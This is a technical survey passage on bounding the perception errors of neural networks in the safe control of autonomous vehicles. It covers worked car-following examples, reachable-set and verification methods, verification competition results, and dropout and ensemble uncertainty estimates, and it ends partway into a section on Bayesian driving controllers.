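# Using the uncertainty of neural network perception in the safe control of autonomous systems

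## From sensor data to control: states, errors and safety

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a self-driving car, a drone or a warehouse robot, that moves without a human operator by repeatedly measuring its surroundings and using the measurements to choose its next action. Many of these machines rely on cameras or on lidar, which measures distances with laser light. A camera image does not directly give the distance to the car ahead, so a deep neural network, a mathematical function whose many parameters engineers fit to example data, estimates it from the image. A network that estimates the system's state from sensor data is called a perception network.

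Perception networks make errors, and these errors carry through to braking and steering. Researchers who work on safe control with learned perception try to bound the error, then design a controller that keeps the machine out of danger as long as the error stays within that bound. Control theory has long had methods for proving that a system stays within limits when its measurement error has a known bound. Machine learning offers ways to estimate how large a network's error is likely to be. Combining the two is hard because a neural network's error has no bound known in advance.

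### The control loop

Capogrosso, Xu and colleagues, in *Learning-Enabled CPS for Edge-Cloud Computing*, use the example of a car that must not hit the vehicle in front of it. (CPS stands for cyber-physical system, a physical machine that software controls.) The camera takes a picture of the road, and the perception network estimates the gap between the vehicles from it. The controller, usually a short program, computes how hard to accelerate or brake, and the engine or brakes carry out the command. The gap changes, and the next picture shows the new gap. Engineers call this a closed loop. The system, its perception and its controller act on each other over time, so an error in one round affects all later rounds.

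The state, x, is the list of quantities that describe the system now. For a vehicle, it may include position, velocity, heading and the distance to the vehicle in front. Simple car-following needs only two numbers: x₁, the gap minus the desired gap, and x₂, the speed at which the gap is growing. The control input, u, is the acceleration that the controller commands. The controller has only an estimate of the state, x̂, and the estimation error is e = x̂ − x.

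The program runs in steps. The time between two steps is the sampling period, h, and k counts the steps. In the simplest model, which is linear, the loop is

x[k+1] = Ax[k] + Bu[k], with u[k] = Kx̂[k].

The matrix A describes how the state evolves when the controller does nothing, B describes how the input changes the state, and the feedback gain K sets how strongly the controller reacts to each part of the estimate. If the car ahead keeps a constant speed and h is 0.1 seconds, the two lines of the model are x₁[k+1] = x₁[k] + 0.1x₂[k] − 0.005u[k] and x₂[k+1] = x₂[k] − 0.1u[k]. A long period h can make the loop unstable, while a very short one loads the processor and can delay other control tasks that share it. Real vehicles are not linear, but a linear model is often a fair approximation near a normal operating point.

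Putting x̂ = x + e into the model shows where perception enters:

x[k+1] = (A + BK)x[k] + BKe[k].

The first term is the behaviour of the car with perfect perception. The second is the estimation error, multiplied by the gain and fed into the engine and brakes. If the network always overestimates the gap by one metre, the car settles one metre too close. Errors that scatter around zero do less harm, since they partly cancel. A larger gain makes the car respond faster but also amplifies the network's errors.

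### Where the error comes from

Some error arises before the network runs, because sensors are noisy and have limited resolution. A car far down the road, for example, may cover only a dozen pixels. More error comes from training. The data are a finite sample of the situations on a road, and the training process is partly random, so two networks trained on the same data can give different answers to the same image. Error also comes from distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the network receives in use. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Tassi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of plants, which look quite different after rain than after a drought.

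Deliberate perturbation, in which somebody changes the input to cause an error, is a separate problem. Much of the research on it considers mathematically small changes, for instance by limiting how much each pixel may change. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), which records discussions among researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation and invited colleagues, objects that practical perturbations are mostly rain, fog and man-made changes to the scene. These can alter every pixel by a lot, so a proof that a network tolerates tiny pixel changes does not cover them.

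*Robust Model Predictive Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles with Perception-based Observers* (Niknejad et al., 2025) treats the errors of learned perception as biased and heavy-tailed, meaning that they lean to one side and that large ones are fairly common. Textbook control designs often assume instead that noise averages to zero and is rarely large. Sometimes the network misses the car ahead altogether. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) compared three controllers for car-following under frequent missed detections. The IDM, a standard formula for how drivers keep their distance, never settled at the desired gap. The other two, which were designed to allow for missed detections, settled there, but one did so slowly and its inputs fluctuated enough to make passengers uncomfortable.

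The sensor-to-actuator delay, the time from taking a measurement to applying the control input computed from it, adds another error. If the gap is closing at five metres per second, an estimate of it that was exact when the camera took the picture is one metre too long 0.2 seconds later. Running part of the network on a remote server increases this delay. A server can hold a larger and more accurate network than a car can, but the data must travel over a wireless link, wait for the computation and travel back, and resending lost packets takes more time. Split computing, which runs the first part of the network in the car and the rest on the server, can reduce the amount of data to send, but the data must still travel to the server and back.

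### Two kinds of uncertainty, and confidence

Researchers usually divide the uncertainty of a prediction into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the data. When a car covers a dozen pixels, the same image fits several distances to it, and no amount of training will show which is correct. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance about the right model. If a network's training data include few motorcycles, training could have produced quite different parameters for motorcycles. By the usual criterion, more training data reduces epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty.

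The criterion is not fully reliable, because a designer can also reduce aleatoric uncertainty by measuring something extra. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two kinds of uncertainty together, makes this point. Adding a radar, for example, makes the system less dependent on the dozen pixels. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call the split a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model and its inputs. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers now use the two terms for too many different concepts.

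The most troubling result for control is Young's (2026) proof, in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, that some epistemic uncertainty does not shrink however much more data is collected from the same source. Young's construction has two conditions and one hidden bit. All the training data come from the first condition, where the labels are coin flips independent of the bit. In the second condition, the label equals the bit. More samples from the first condition therefore leave the uncertainty about the second unchanged, but one sample from the second removes it. In driving, the first condition might be daylight and the second night, so more daylight driving could leave the behaviour at night as uncertain as before.

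Young also examines the standard practical measure of epistemic uncertainty, the disagreement among several separately trained networks. In one experiment, this disagreement fell a thousandfold while the true uncertainty did not change. Agreement among networks is therefore weak evidence that the error is small, and it is weakest in conditions missing from the training data.

A confident output can also be wrong. A network that sorts images into classes typically gives each class a score, and the scores must add up to one. If a network that has learned only cats and dogs is shown a bird, it must divide the scores between those two classes. If the bird's features fit "dog" even less than "cat", the output may be a confident "cat". Gawlikowski and colleagues show the same effect with handwritten digits, where a network assigns high confidence to the wrong digit after some rotations. With certain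 common designs, the confidence even rises as the input moves further from the training data.

A network that estimates distance may output only a value, such as "23.4 metres", with no measure of confidence. Some networks also output a standard deviation, but that number comes from the same training and can be wrong when the estimate is wrong. A controller needs an error bound, η, that the estimation error stays within, either always or with a stated probability. One way to obtain this bound is conformal prediction, which uses past errors on held-out data.

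### What counts as safe

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines the safe set as every state outside a given unsafe set. For the following car, the unsafe states are those with a gap of zero or less. The system is safe if, whenever it starts in the safe set, it never leaves. Control theorists call a set with this property forward invariant, and *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) equates safety with forward invariance.

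The set of all states with a positive gap is not forward invariant for any real car. A car one metre behind the next bumper and closing at ten metres per second is still in that set, but no brakes can keep it there. Designers therefore look for a smaller safe set that excludes states from which a crash is already unavoidable.

Membership of a set is a yes-or-no matter, and engineers often want to know how much a given error costs. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues, in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, use two measures over a finite window of H steps. The first is the maximum deviation from an ideal trajectory, the one the system would follow if nothing went wrong:

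D = max over k of d(x[k], x_nom[k]),

where d is a distance between states and x_nom is the ideal trajectory. If that trajectory always keeps at least a distance D_safe from the unsafe states, a deviation below D_safe keeps the system safe.

The second measure needs no ideal trajectory. The reachable set X[k] contains all states the system could be in at step k, allowing for its errors and disturbances. Its diameter is the largest distance between any two of its states, and the maximum diameter over the window is

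Diam = max over k of max over x, y in X[k] of d(x, y).

Xu and colleagues give the example of a network whose estimate of each quantity may be off by up to 20 per cent, or three metres when the gap is fifteen metres. The diameter measures how far such errors spread the possible states as the loop runs. A small diameter means that the car's position is predictable, but it does not ensure safety, because the predicted path may still lead to a collision with the car ahead.

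Stability, the property that classical control theory studies most, does not guarantee safety. A system is asymptotically stable if its state stays near an equilibrium after a small disturbance and eventually returns to it, but the state can pass through unsafe values on the way. In the car-following model above, suppose that perception is perfect, both cars start at the same speed, and the gap is 15 metres when the desired gap is 5 metres. With the controller u = 0.25x₁ + 0.2x₂, the eigenvalues of A + BK, which determine whether deviations grow or shrink, both have magnitude 0.99. The system is stable because this is below 1. However, the car reaches the desired gap with too much speed, and the cars collide after about 5.6 seconds, when the gap reaches zero. The equations do not model the collision, so the calculated gap continues to minus half a metre and later settles at 5 metres.

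Raising the second gain from 0.2 to 1 makes the car slow earlier, so the gap never falls below 5 metres. *Homogeneous Control Systems on Cones and Nonovershooting Finite-time Stabilizers* (2023) gives the general condition. If the system is stable and the set of states on the safe side of the limit is invariant, every trajectory that starts in that set converges without crossing the limit.

### Three kinds of claim

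"The car is safe" can mean a worst-case guarantee, a probabilistic guarantee or an experimental result. He, Fan and colleagues (2025) define these formally in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*. Let f(s) be 1 if the system fails in scenario s and 0 otherwise. A worst-case guarantee is a proof that f(s) = 0 for every possible scenario. A probabilistic guarantee is a proof that the average of f, with scenarios weighted by how often they occur in use, is below a threshold θ. An experimental result is the average of f over n tested scenarios.

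He and colleagues want road vehicles to aim for probabilistic guarantees. They argue that worst-case proofs need too much computation for complex networks and make the system too cautious, and that society already accepts thresholds elsewhere, such as 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft. They make a good case for feasibility, but the NSF workshop report notes that such guarantees depend on assumptions about the distribution of inputs and are brittle when it shifts. A threshold of 10⁻⁹ also concerns the events for which data are scarcest.

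Experiments alone come nowhere near establishing such numbers. A hundred independent runs without a failure are still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of about 3 per cent. *VISION-SLS* (2026), a method for planning and control from learned perception, kept 100 per cent of runs safe in a test with a model racing car, against 93 per cent reported for an earlier method. These percentages describe only particular runs in a particular setting. The method also has a worst-case guarantee, which covers every run in which the bound on the perception error is valid, but no others.

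Every guarantee depends on conditions like this, and those about perception tend to get the least attention. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on cyber-physical systems. Safety was the most common guarantee, but only 8.5 per cent of the labels they gave to assumptions concerned sensing and perception, against 53.8 per cent for modelling. Many analyses seemed to rely on accurate sensing without stating that assumption. A proof about the following car applies on the road only if |e[k]| ≤ η holds there, so someone has to find an η for which it does.

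## Computed error bounds and reachable sets

One way to find η is to compute it from the perception network itself. A trained network is a fixed formula, so a program can work out how far its output can move when its input changes by a limited amount. *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems* (Wang, Huang et al., 2021) turns a limit on the error of each pixel into an error bound on the state estimate. It then uses that bound to compute the reachable set over the next few control steps and checks whether all of it lies in the safe set.

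### From pixel errors to an error bound

Suppose noise or an attacker changes each pixel of an image by at most δ. Output range analysis computes a set that contains every output the network could give for such an image. The set may be larger than necessary, which only makes the result cautious. The error bound η is the largest distance between the true state and any point in the set.

A layer of a network computes weighted sums of its inputs and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. The most common is ReLU, relu(y) = max(y, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each sum together with its ReLU is a neuron. Weighted sums are easy to bound, but a neuron whose sum can have either sign may output the sum or zero, so a network with n such neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations to consider. Programs therefore often replace ReLU with a simpler shape that contains its graph,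 called a relaxation.

The choice of relaxation matters even for a network with one input, z, and two neurons. Let z lie between −1 and 1, and let the output be relu(z) − relu(2z − 1). The true output range is 0 to 0.5.

Interval propagation keeps only the lowest and highest possible value of each neuron. Here both neurons range from 0 to 1, so their difference seems to range from −1 to 1. The calculation ignores that both neurons depend on the same z. The first is 1 whenever the second is 1, so the difference can't be −1. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) proves that such overestimates shrink as the input interval narrows, so a program can split the input into pieces, bound each piece and join the results. With four equal pieces for z, the range in the example falls to −0.5 to 1. Splitting soon becomes impractical for images, because halving the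 interval of every pixel in a 28 × 28 image gives 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces.

A linear relaxation encloses the graph of ReLU in a triangle. If y lies between a < 0 and b > 0, the neuron's output is at least 0, at least y, and at most b(y − a)/(b − a), the straight line between the two end points. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, then gives bounds of −0.5 and 0.75 for the example. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) reports that, on three networks that recognise handwritten digits, a linear relaxation gives output intervals at least 100 per cent tighter than plain intervals do.

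A mixed-integer formulation gives each neuron an extra variable that is 0 or 1, depending on the sign of y. This describes ReLU exactly and yields the true range of 0 to 0.5, but the computation required can double with each added neuron.

LayR, a tool by Wang and colleagues, combines all three. It starts with intervals, tightens them with a linear relaxation, and then picks out important neurons and refines their ranges layer by layer. Each refinement uses only a few preceding layers, which saves time but loses some precision. *Safety-Assured Design and Adaptation of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reports that LayR did significantly better than two established verifiers, ERAN and NNV, on several common datasets.

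### From an error bound to a reachable set

The second step starts from X[0], the set of all states within η of the current estimate. Each later set follows from the one before:

X[k+1] = (A + BK)X[k] ⊕ (−BK)[−η, η] ⊕ EW.

This is the closed-loop equation from the car-following example, with sets in place of numbers and an added term for disturbances. W is the set of possible disturbances, such as gusts of wind, and E converts a disturbance into its effect over one sampling period. (The minus sign appears because Wang and colleagues define the error here as x − x̂, but it makes no difference because the interval is symmetric.) The symbol ⊕ is the Minkowski sum, the set of all sums of one element from each set. For example, [1, 2] ⊕ [−0.5, 0.5] = [0.5, 2.5].

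If none of the sets X[0] to X[T] overlaps the unsafe states, no sequence of errors within η and disturbances within W can make the system unsafe at any of those steps. If one does overlap, the system may be unsafe, or the computed set may be too large.

A system with a single state shows how the controller's gain affects the result. Let x be a car's distance in metres from the centre of its lane, and let the controller remove a fraction g of the estimated distance at every step:

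x[k+1] = x[k] − g·x̂[k] + w[k].

Let the error bound be η = 0.5 and the disturbance at most 0.05 in either direction. Putting x̂ = x + e into the equation gives x[k+1] = (1 − g)x[k] − g·e[k] + w[k]. If the reachable set at step k stretches a distance r[k] on either side of the centre, then

r[k+1] = |1 − g|·r[k] + gη + 0.05.

With g = 0.6 and r[0] = 0.5, the half-width grows to 0.55, 0.57 and 0.578 in the first three steps. It levels off where r[k+1] = r[k], at

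r = (gη + 0.05)/(1 − |1 − g|).

This is 0.58 for g = 0.6, 0.75 for g = 0.2 and 1.6 for g = 1.5. All three controllers are stable because |1 − g| is below 1, but only the first two are safe if the lane leaves one metre on each side.

For gains up to 1, the formula simplifies to η + 0.05/g. The half-width can never fall below η, because perception error can hide an offset of that size from the controller. A low gain adds to this because disturbances build up before the controller removes them. Above 1, the controller overcorrects, and perception errors start to drive the car from side to side. At g = 1.5, the worst-case errors alternate in sign. When the car is at 1.6 metres, the network estimates 2.1 and the car swings to −1.6, where the network estimates −2.1, and so on. At g = 0.2, the worst-case error is constant. The car stays at 0.75 metres while the network estimates 0.25, and the small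 correction only just cancels the disturbance.

The best gain in this worst-case calculation is 1, which gives 0.55 metres. Someone who expected random errors would choose a lower gain, because it averages them out. If the errors are independent with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the car's position has a standard deviation of σ√(g/(2 − g)), which is a third of σ at g = 0.2 and about two thirds at g = 0.6. The reachable set does not account for this averaging, which is prudent when a network's errors persist from one image to the next but overly cautious when they do not.

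### The two case studies

Wang and colleagues tested the two steps separately. For the first, they trained three small networks to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 grey images. The networks differ only in the function they apply at the end. The last layer's continuous output before classification served as a stand-in for a physical state. LayR computed bounds for 100 test images with a pixel error of ±0.01.

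| Final function | Range of the output | Average error bound | Largest error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.09 to 1.19 | −0.10 to 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.29 |
| ReLU | −2.12 to 1.23 | −0.19 to 0.19 | −0.47 to 0.51 |
| Sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) | −15.9 to 14.7 | −2.23 to 1.80 | −4.88 to 2.90 |

The largest error bound for the first network is 0.29, or 23 per cent of the output range. For the other two networks, the largest bound is about 15 per cent of the range. A 23 per cent bound for a network that estimates gaps of up to 50 metres would allow errors of more than 11 metres, and few controllers could use such an estimate. Wang and colleagues think the approximation is probably too pessimistic for some images, but without the exact ranges they cannot say how much it inflates the bound.

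The second case study concerns a DC motor, whose state is its speed and current. Both must stay between −0.5 and 0.5. The controller sets the voltage every 20 milliseconds. The researchers assumed an error bound of 0.05 on each quantity and disturbances of up to 0.05, and started from an estimate of 0.45 for both. They compared four stable controllers. The recursion proved all but the second safe over 15 steps.

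Here the failure is real and not a result of slack. Suppose speed and current are both 0.5 and the estimates are both 0.45, as the error bound allows. The second controller responds to a high speed by raising the voltage, here to 0.75. According to the motor equations, the current then exceeds its limit in the first step.

Wang and colleagues also varied the error bound η for the first controller. They could prove safety for η up to 0.05, but not for 0.1 or more. They suggest using such an analysis to choose a perception network, but these results are little help in judging the controller. Because the estimate starts at 0.45 and the limit is 0.5, any η above 0.05 puts part of X[0] outside the safe set before the motor moves. If the estimate starts at zero and η = 0.1, the same recursion keeps both quantities below 0.13.

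### What the method leaves open

Wang and colleagues did not connect the two halves. The motor's error bound did not come from a network, and no controller used the output of the digit networks. They attribute this to a lack of suitable examples and to slow computation. This separation is common in the field. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026), a paper on verifying networks that locate key points in images, notes that the usual verification methods analyse a network's inputs and outputs in isolation.

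The method also assumes that the network is exact on unperturbed images. The computed η bounds only how much the output changes when the pixels change. If the network estimates 23 metres from a clean image of a car 20 metres away, η does not include the three-metre error. Wang and colleagues note that a bound on this inaccuracy would be easy to add but is in general very hard to derive. A proof would need a mathematical description of the true distance in every possible image.

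Another gap is that LayR computes η for the image the camera has just taken, but the recursion uses the same η for images taken over the next 15 steps. Those images may be quite different, and the network may be more sensitive to errors in them. Wang and colleagues therefore require a check that future images stay within the region for which η holds.

The property that LayR bounds is local robustness, which limits how much the output can change around one given image. Global robustness limits the change around every image in a region D. A network N is globally robust with limits δ and ε if

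for all images y₁ and y₂ in D, ‖y₁ − y₂‖ ≤ δ implies ‖N(y₁) − N(y₂)‖ ≤ ε.

A global bound also holds for future images, and engineers can compute it before the system goes into use. It is much harder to compute than a bound around a single image, where most neurons keep the same sign and a program can treat them as linear. Over a whole region, many more neurons can take either sign. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

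Global robustness is central to the open problems that Wang and colleagues list. Their own method addresses safety only at run time, over a finite period and with bounded pixel errors. One harder problem is to prove at design time that the system stays safe forever, for every image it might receive. Another is to find the largest pixel error that a system can tolerate, which means working backward from safety to perception. The others are to find a perception network that is safe with a given controller, to find a controller that is safe with a given network, and to design the two together.

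### Certifying a network for all images

*Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, by three of the same researchers (Wang, Huang and Zhu), addresses the design-time problem by comparing two copies of the network. One copy receives any image from the permitted region, and the other receives the same image with each pixel changed by at most δ. The program searches for the largest possible difference between their outputs.

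Earlier work linked the copies only at their inputs and outputs, which makes relaxation very imprecise. Suppose a neuron's sum lies between −1 and 1 and differs by at most 0.01 between the copies. When the sum is 0, the triangle described above allows the neuron's output to be anything from 0 to 0.5. A program that relaxes each copy separately must therefore allow for a difference of 0.5, although the true limit is 0.01 because ReLU never enlarges a difference. The new encoding, described in the longer version of the paper (2022), adds variables for the difference between the copies at every hidden neuron, so the program can bound these differences directly.

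The researchers compared their program with two exact methods on networks that predict the fuel consumption of cars. On a network with 16 neurons, the exact solver Reluplex took eight hours, a mixed-integer solver took 0.8 seconds and their program took one second. With 64 neurons, neither exact method finished within a day, while their program took 50 seconds. Where exact answers were available, the program's bounds were about 13 to 40 per cent too large. The program also certified a digit-recognition network with 5,824 neurons in three and a half hours. No exact answer is available for that network, but the bounds were less than three times the largest change the researchers could produce by attacking it.

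They then combined perception and control in a simulation of one car following another. A five-layer network estimates the distance to the car ahead from 24 × 48 pixel colour images, and the controller sets the acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The car is safe if the distance stays between 0.5 and 1.9 and its speed between 0.1 and 0.7, in simulation units. The researchers assumed that the car measures its own speed exactly and that each pixel is off by at most 2/255 of its range.

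The error in the distance has two parts. The certified change due to pixel errors is at most 0.0568, and the network's inaccuracy on clean images is at most 0.0730, so the total error is at most 0.1298. The researchers computed a forward invariant set that allows for the errors and disturbances, and found that the controller keeps the car safe with distance errors of up to 0.14. Because the total error is below this limit, they concluded that the system is safe.

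The larger of the two parts, 0.0730, is not proved, however. It is the worst error that the researchers found in their dataset. If the network's error on some new image were 14 per cent larger than that, the total would exceed 0.14 and the proof would no longer apply. The safety claim is therefore a worst-case guarantee for pixel errors, but it relies on a measurement of the network's accuracy. Conformal prediction is a more careful way to obtain such a bound from data, though the bound holds only with a stated probability.

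Simulated attacks agreed with the certificate. In more than 1,000 minutes of driving with pixel errors of 2/255, the distance error never exceeded 0.14. At 5/255 it sometimes did, but the car stayed safe. At 10/255, about 17 per cent of the simulations reached unsafe states. The attack changed the image in only one step, so a stronger attack might have led to unsafe states at 5/255.

Global certification has remained difficult for classifiers. According to *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), verifiers for local robustness can handle thousands of neurons, but verifiers for one kind of global robustness that takes the network's confidence into account could previously handle only tens. The twin-network study handled much larger networks, but its method bounds the change in a numerical output, and the bound can be loose.

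### Changes in the scene

Limiting how much each pixel can change works for sensor noise but not for movement. If a camera turns slightly, edges in the image shift, and pixels along them may go from black to white. A pixel bound large enough to allow for this would also allow almost any other image. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) therefore describes uncertainty with a few geometric quantities, such as an angle, and computes how these change the image.

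One example is Acrobot, a simulated robot made of two linked arms. Suppose the first arm's angle is between 45 and 50 degrees, and the second's is between 10 and 13. The image of the first arm is a fixed picture rotated by some angle in its range. The image of the second arm is another picture, rotated and then shifted to the end of the first arm. For every pixel of each arm, the program computes two linear functions of the movement, one at or below the pixel's true value and one at or above it. It then combines the bounds for the arms with the background to get bounds on the whole image.

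The rest of the calculation resembles the two steps above. The program uses linear relaxations to carry the image bounds through the controller and get a range of control inputs. It combines this range with a model of the robot's motion to compute the reachable set at the next time step, then repeats the calculation from there. The controllers in this study turn images directly into actions, so there is no state estimate and no separate η.

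Estornell and colleagues tested the method on Acrobot and two other standard simulations, a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart, with colour images of up to 100 × 100 pixels. It gave useful reachable sets for several steps ahead. They say earlier methods could not produce a guaranteed set under such changes for Acrobot or the cart, even for one step. Bounding the largest images took 4 seconds for the pendulum, 17 for the cart and 26 for Acrobot. The sets became looser with every step. They also tended to be looser for larger images, but resolution may not be the cause, because each image size had its own controller.

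These guarantees depend on an exact rule for computing the image from the system's state. Simulations have such a rule, but real roads, with their shadows, rain and unfamiliar vehicles, do not. Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that real-world use would need further guarantees about the difference between simulation and reality.

Other researchers train a second network to stand in for the camera. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses one that generates images from the physical state. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also uses a learned substitute for perception, with random variation. Its procedure first simulates many starting states, which takes little compute and finds most failures, and then attempts a proof only for the remaining states. A learned substitute can represent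 scenes that nobody could describe by hand, but the proof holds for the generated images rather than real ones. As Estornell and colleagues point out, a reachable set computed this way may leave out states that the real system can reach.

### How large a network can be

Since 2020, an annual competition has measured how well programs verify neural networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) still called verification an open problem in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. That year, VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, was in the extended track, which is for tests that fewer than half of the teams voted to include in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that VGG16 was in the main track a year later. The winning program,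 α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 VGG16 properties.

The table shows the best results of 2026 on some of the vision tests. A program solves a case if it proves the property or finds a counterexample.

| Test | Parameters | Cases solved by the best program |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, photographs | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Residual network, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 178 of 200 |
| Residual networks, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
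| Indoor objects, moving camera | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 99 of 100 |
| Distance to a vehicle, generated images | 0.5 to 68 million | 20 of 21 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard a property is to verify. Some of the VGG16 properties allow only one pixel of the image to change, which leaves most of the network's behaviour fixed. In the moving-camera test, the camera shifts by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees, far less than a camera on a car moves whenever the road is uneven.

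The test closest to car-following joins a network that draws a vehicle at a given distance to one that estimates the distance from the picture. The estimate must stay within a range slightly wider than that of the given distances. The best verification programs proved that it does in 8 cases and, in 12 others, found counterexamples showing that the network did not meet this bound.

Newer kinds of network are harder to verify. The competition's two vision transformers, which use the architecture behind many current image models, have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, yet α,β-CROWN proved 123 of their 200 properties. Another program, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but the test's designers had removed most cases with counterexamples, so a program that accepts false properties would probably not have been caught. ACT gave ten incorrect results elsewhere in the main track.

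Such mistakes matter because a guarantee is only as reliable as the program that computes it. Eight of the 13 programs in the 2026 main track gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, though α,β-CROWN did so only once in more than 3,000 cases. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) found that attackers could exploit errors in earlier programs for certifying globally robust classifiers. Some of those programs relied on a numerical approximation that does not guarantee a safe answer. The paper presents a replacement written in Dafny, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof that the code is correct.

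Speed also limits the use of these programs in a moving vehicle. The competition allowed 100 seconds for each image in the tests with 100 and 200 classes, on machines with a powerful graphics processor, whereas the simulated car above needs a new control input every 0.1 seconds. Local bounds for large networks are therefore mainly a tool for the design stage, when the images that the car will encounter are still unknown. The property format that the competition introduced in 2026 can at least express comparisons between several runs of one network, which global robustness requires. For the largest networks and inputs, the verifier NNV can already use conformal prediction instead of exact bounds, but its guarantees are then only probabilistic.

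## Statistical error estimates and conformal calibration

The safety proof for the simulated following car relied on the largest error that its designers had found in a dataset. Statistical methods instead estimate the likely size of the error for each image, usually as a standard deviation, σ. On its own, σ is not an error bound, because the true error need not be proportional to it. Conformal prediction multiplies σ by a factor computed from past errors to give an error bound that holds with a stated probability.

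### Networks that estimate their own uncertainty

An engineer can give a perception network a second output, σ, and train both outputs together. Training then looks for parameters that make

(x̂ − x)²/(2σ²) + log σ

small on average over the training images. The first term is large when the error is much larger than σ. The second grows with σ, so reporting a huge σ for every image does not pay. For any given error, the sum is lowest when σ equals the size of that error. After training, σ therefore tends to be larger for the kinds of image on which the estimates were poor.

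This output mainly reflects aleatoric uncertainty. Estimating epistemic uncertainty takes more than one set of parameters. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its parameters, w, instead of a single value for each. The designer chooses a prior distribution, and the training data D turn it into a posterior distribution p(w | D), which favours parameters that fit the data. The prediction averages over the posterior:

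p(x | image, D) = ∫ p(x | image, w) p(w | D) dw.

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a deep network, so programs average over M sampled sets of parameters. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws these samples by simulating a ball rolling over a surface that is lower where parameters are more likely. The distribution of its samples approaches the true posterior as their number grows, but the method needs too much computation for most large networks. Variational inference, which is faster, fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, often an independent normal distribution for each parameter, and samples from that. Gillis and Trappenberg note that this doubles the number of parameters and captures only one of the regions that contain good parameters.

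Monte Carlo dropout requires even less computation. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of neurons at each step, which keeps the network from relying too heavily on any one. Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout on after training and runs the same image through the network M times. A deep ensemble consists of M networks trained separately on the same data from different random starting points.

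All these methods produce M estimates μₘ and, if the networks have the second output, M variances σₘ². The combined mean and variance are

μ = (1/M) Σ μₘ

σ² = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ)².

The first part of the variance is the average of the networks' own variances. The second is the disagreement between their estimates, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty. Suppose five networks estimate the gap to the car ahead as 24.1, 24.9, 25.0, 25.3 and 25.7 metres, each with a standard deviation of 0.6. The mean is 25 metres. The average variance is 0.36 and the disagreement is 0.28, so σ² = 0.64 and σ = 0.8 metres.

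The extra runs take time. According to *ELLIPSE* (2026), a paper on choosing waypoints for robots, the delay rules out both dropout and ensembles for real-time robotics. *Implicit Virtual Leader* (2026), which estimates the relative positions of robots from camera images, saves time by running its large image network once and repeating only the smaller layers that follow, 30 times with dropout.

### Why the variance is not an error bound

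With dropout, σ depends partly on the dropout rate p, which has nothing to do with the road. Suppose one neuron in the last layer contributes 5 metres to a distance estimate. The neuron is off in a fraction p of the runs, and the program raises its contribution to 5/(1 − p) metres in the others to keep the average at 5. The contribution then has a standard deviation of 5√(p/(1 − p)) metres, which is 1.7 metres for p = 0.1 and 2.5 metres for p = 0.2. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 thus increases the reported uncertainty by half, although the trained parameters are the same. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes this sensitivity and adds that dropout often underestimates epistemic uncertainty.

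In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) tested whether dropout's uncertainty estimates rise where data are missing. They trained small networks on noisy points from a known curve, leaving a gap in the middle. Two Bayesian reference models correctly gave much less certain predictions inside the gap, but the dropout variance stayed nearly constant. In a two-dimensional version, it again stayed constant even though the errors inside the gap were large. Combining dropout networks trained from different starting points gave a more sensible result, but this requires training an ensemble. The researchers want further experiments before anyone rejects the method altogether.

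A different weakness of ensembles is that their members can share a mistake. If every distance label in the training data is two metres too high, five networks trained on it will agree closely on a wrong distance. Growing agreement did not mean less uncertainty in Young's experiment either.

### Bayesian driving controllers

Researchers hoped early on that such estimates would make self-driving cars safer, even without a guarantee. In 2019, Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues tested three kinds of Bayesian neural network in the driving simulator CARLA (*Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*). The networks turned small greyscale camera images directly into steering angles, without a separate state estimate.

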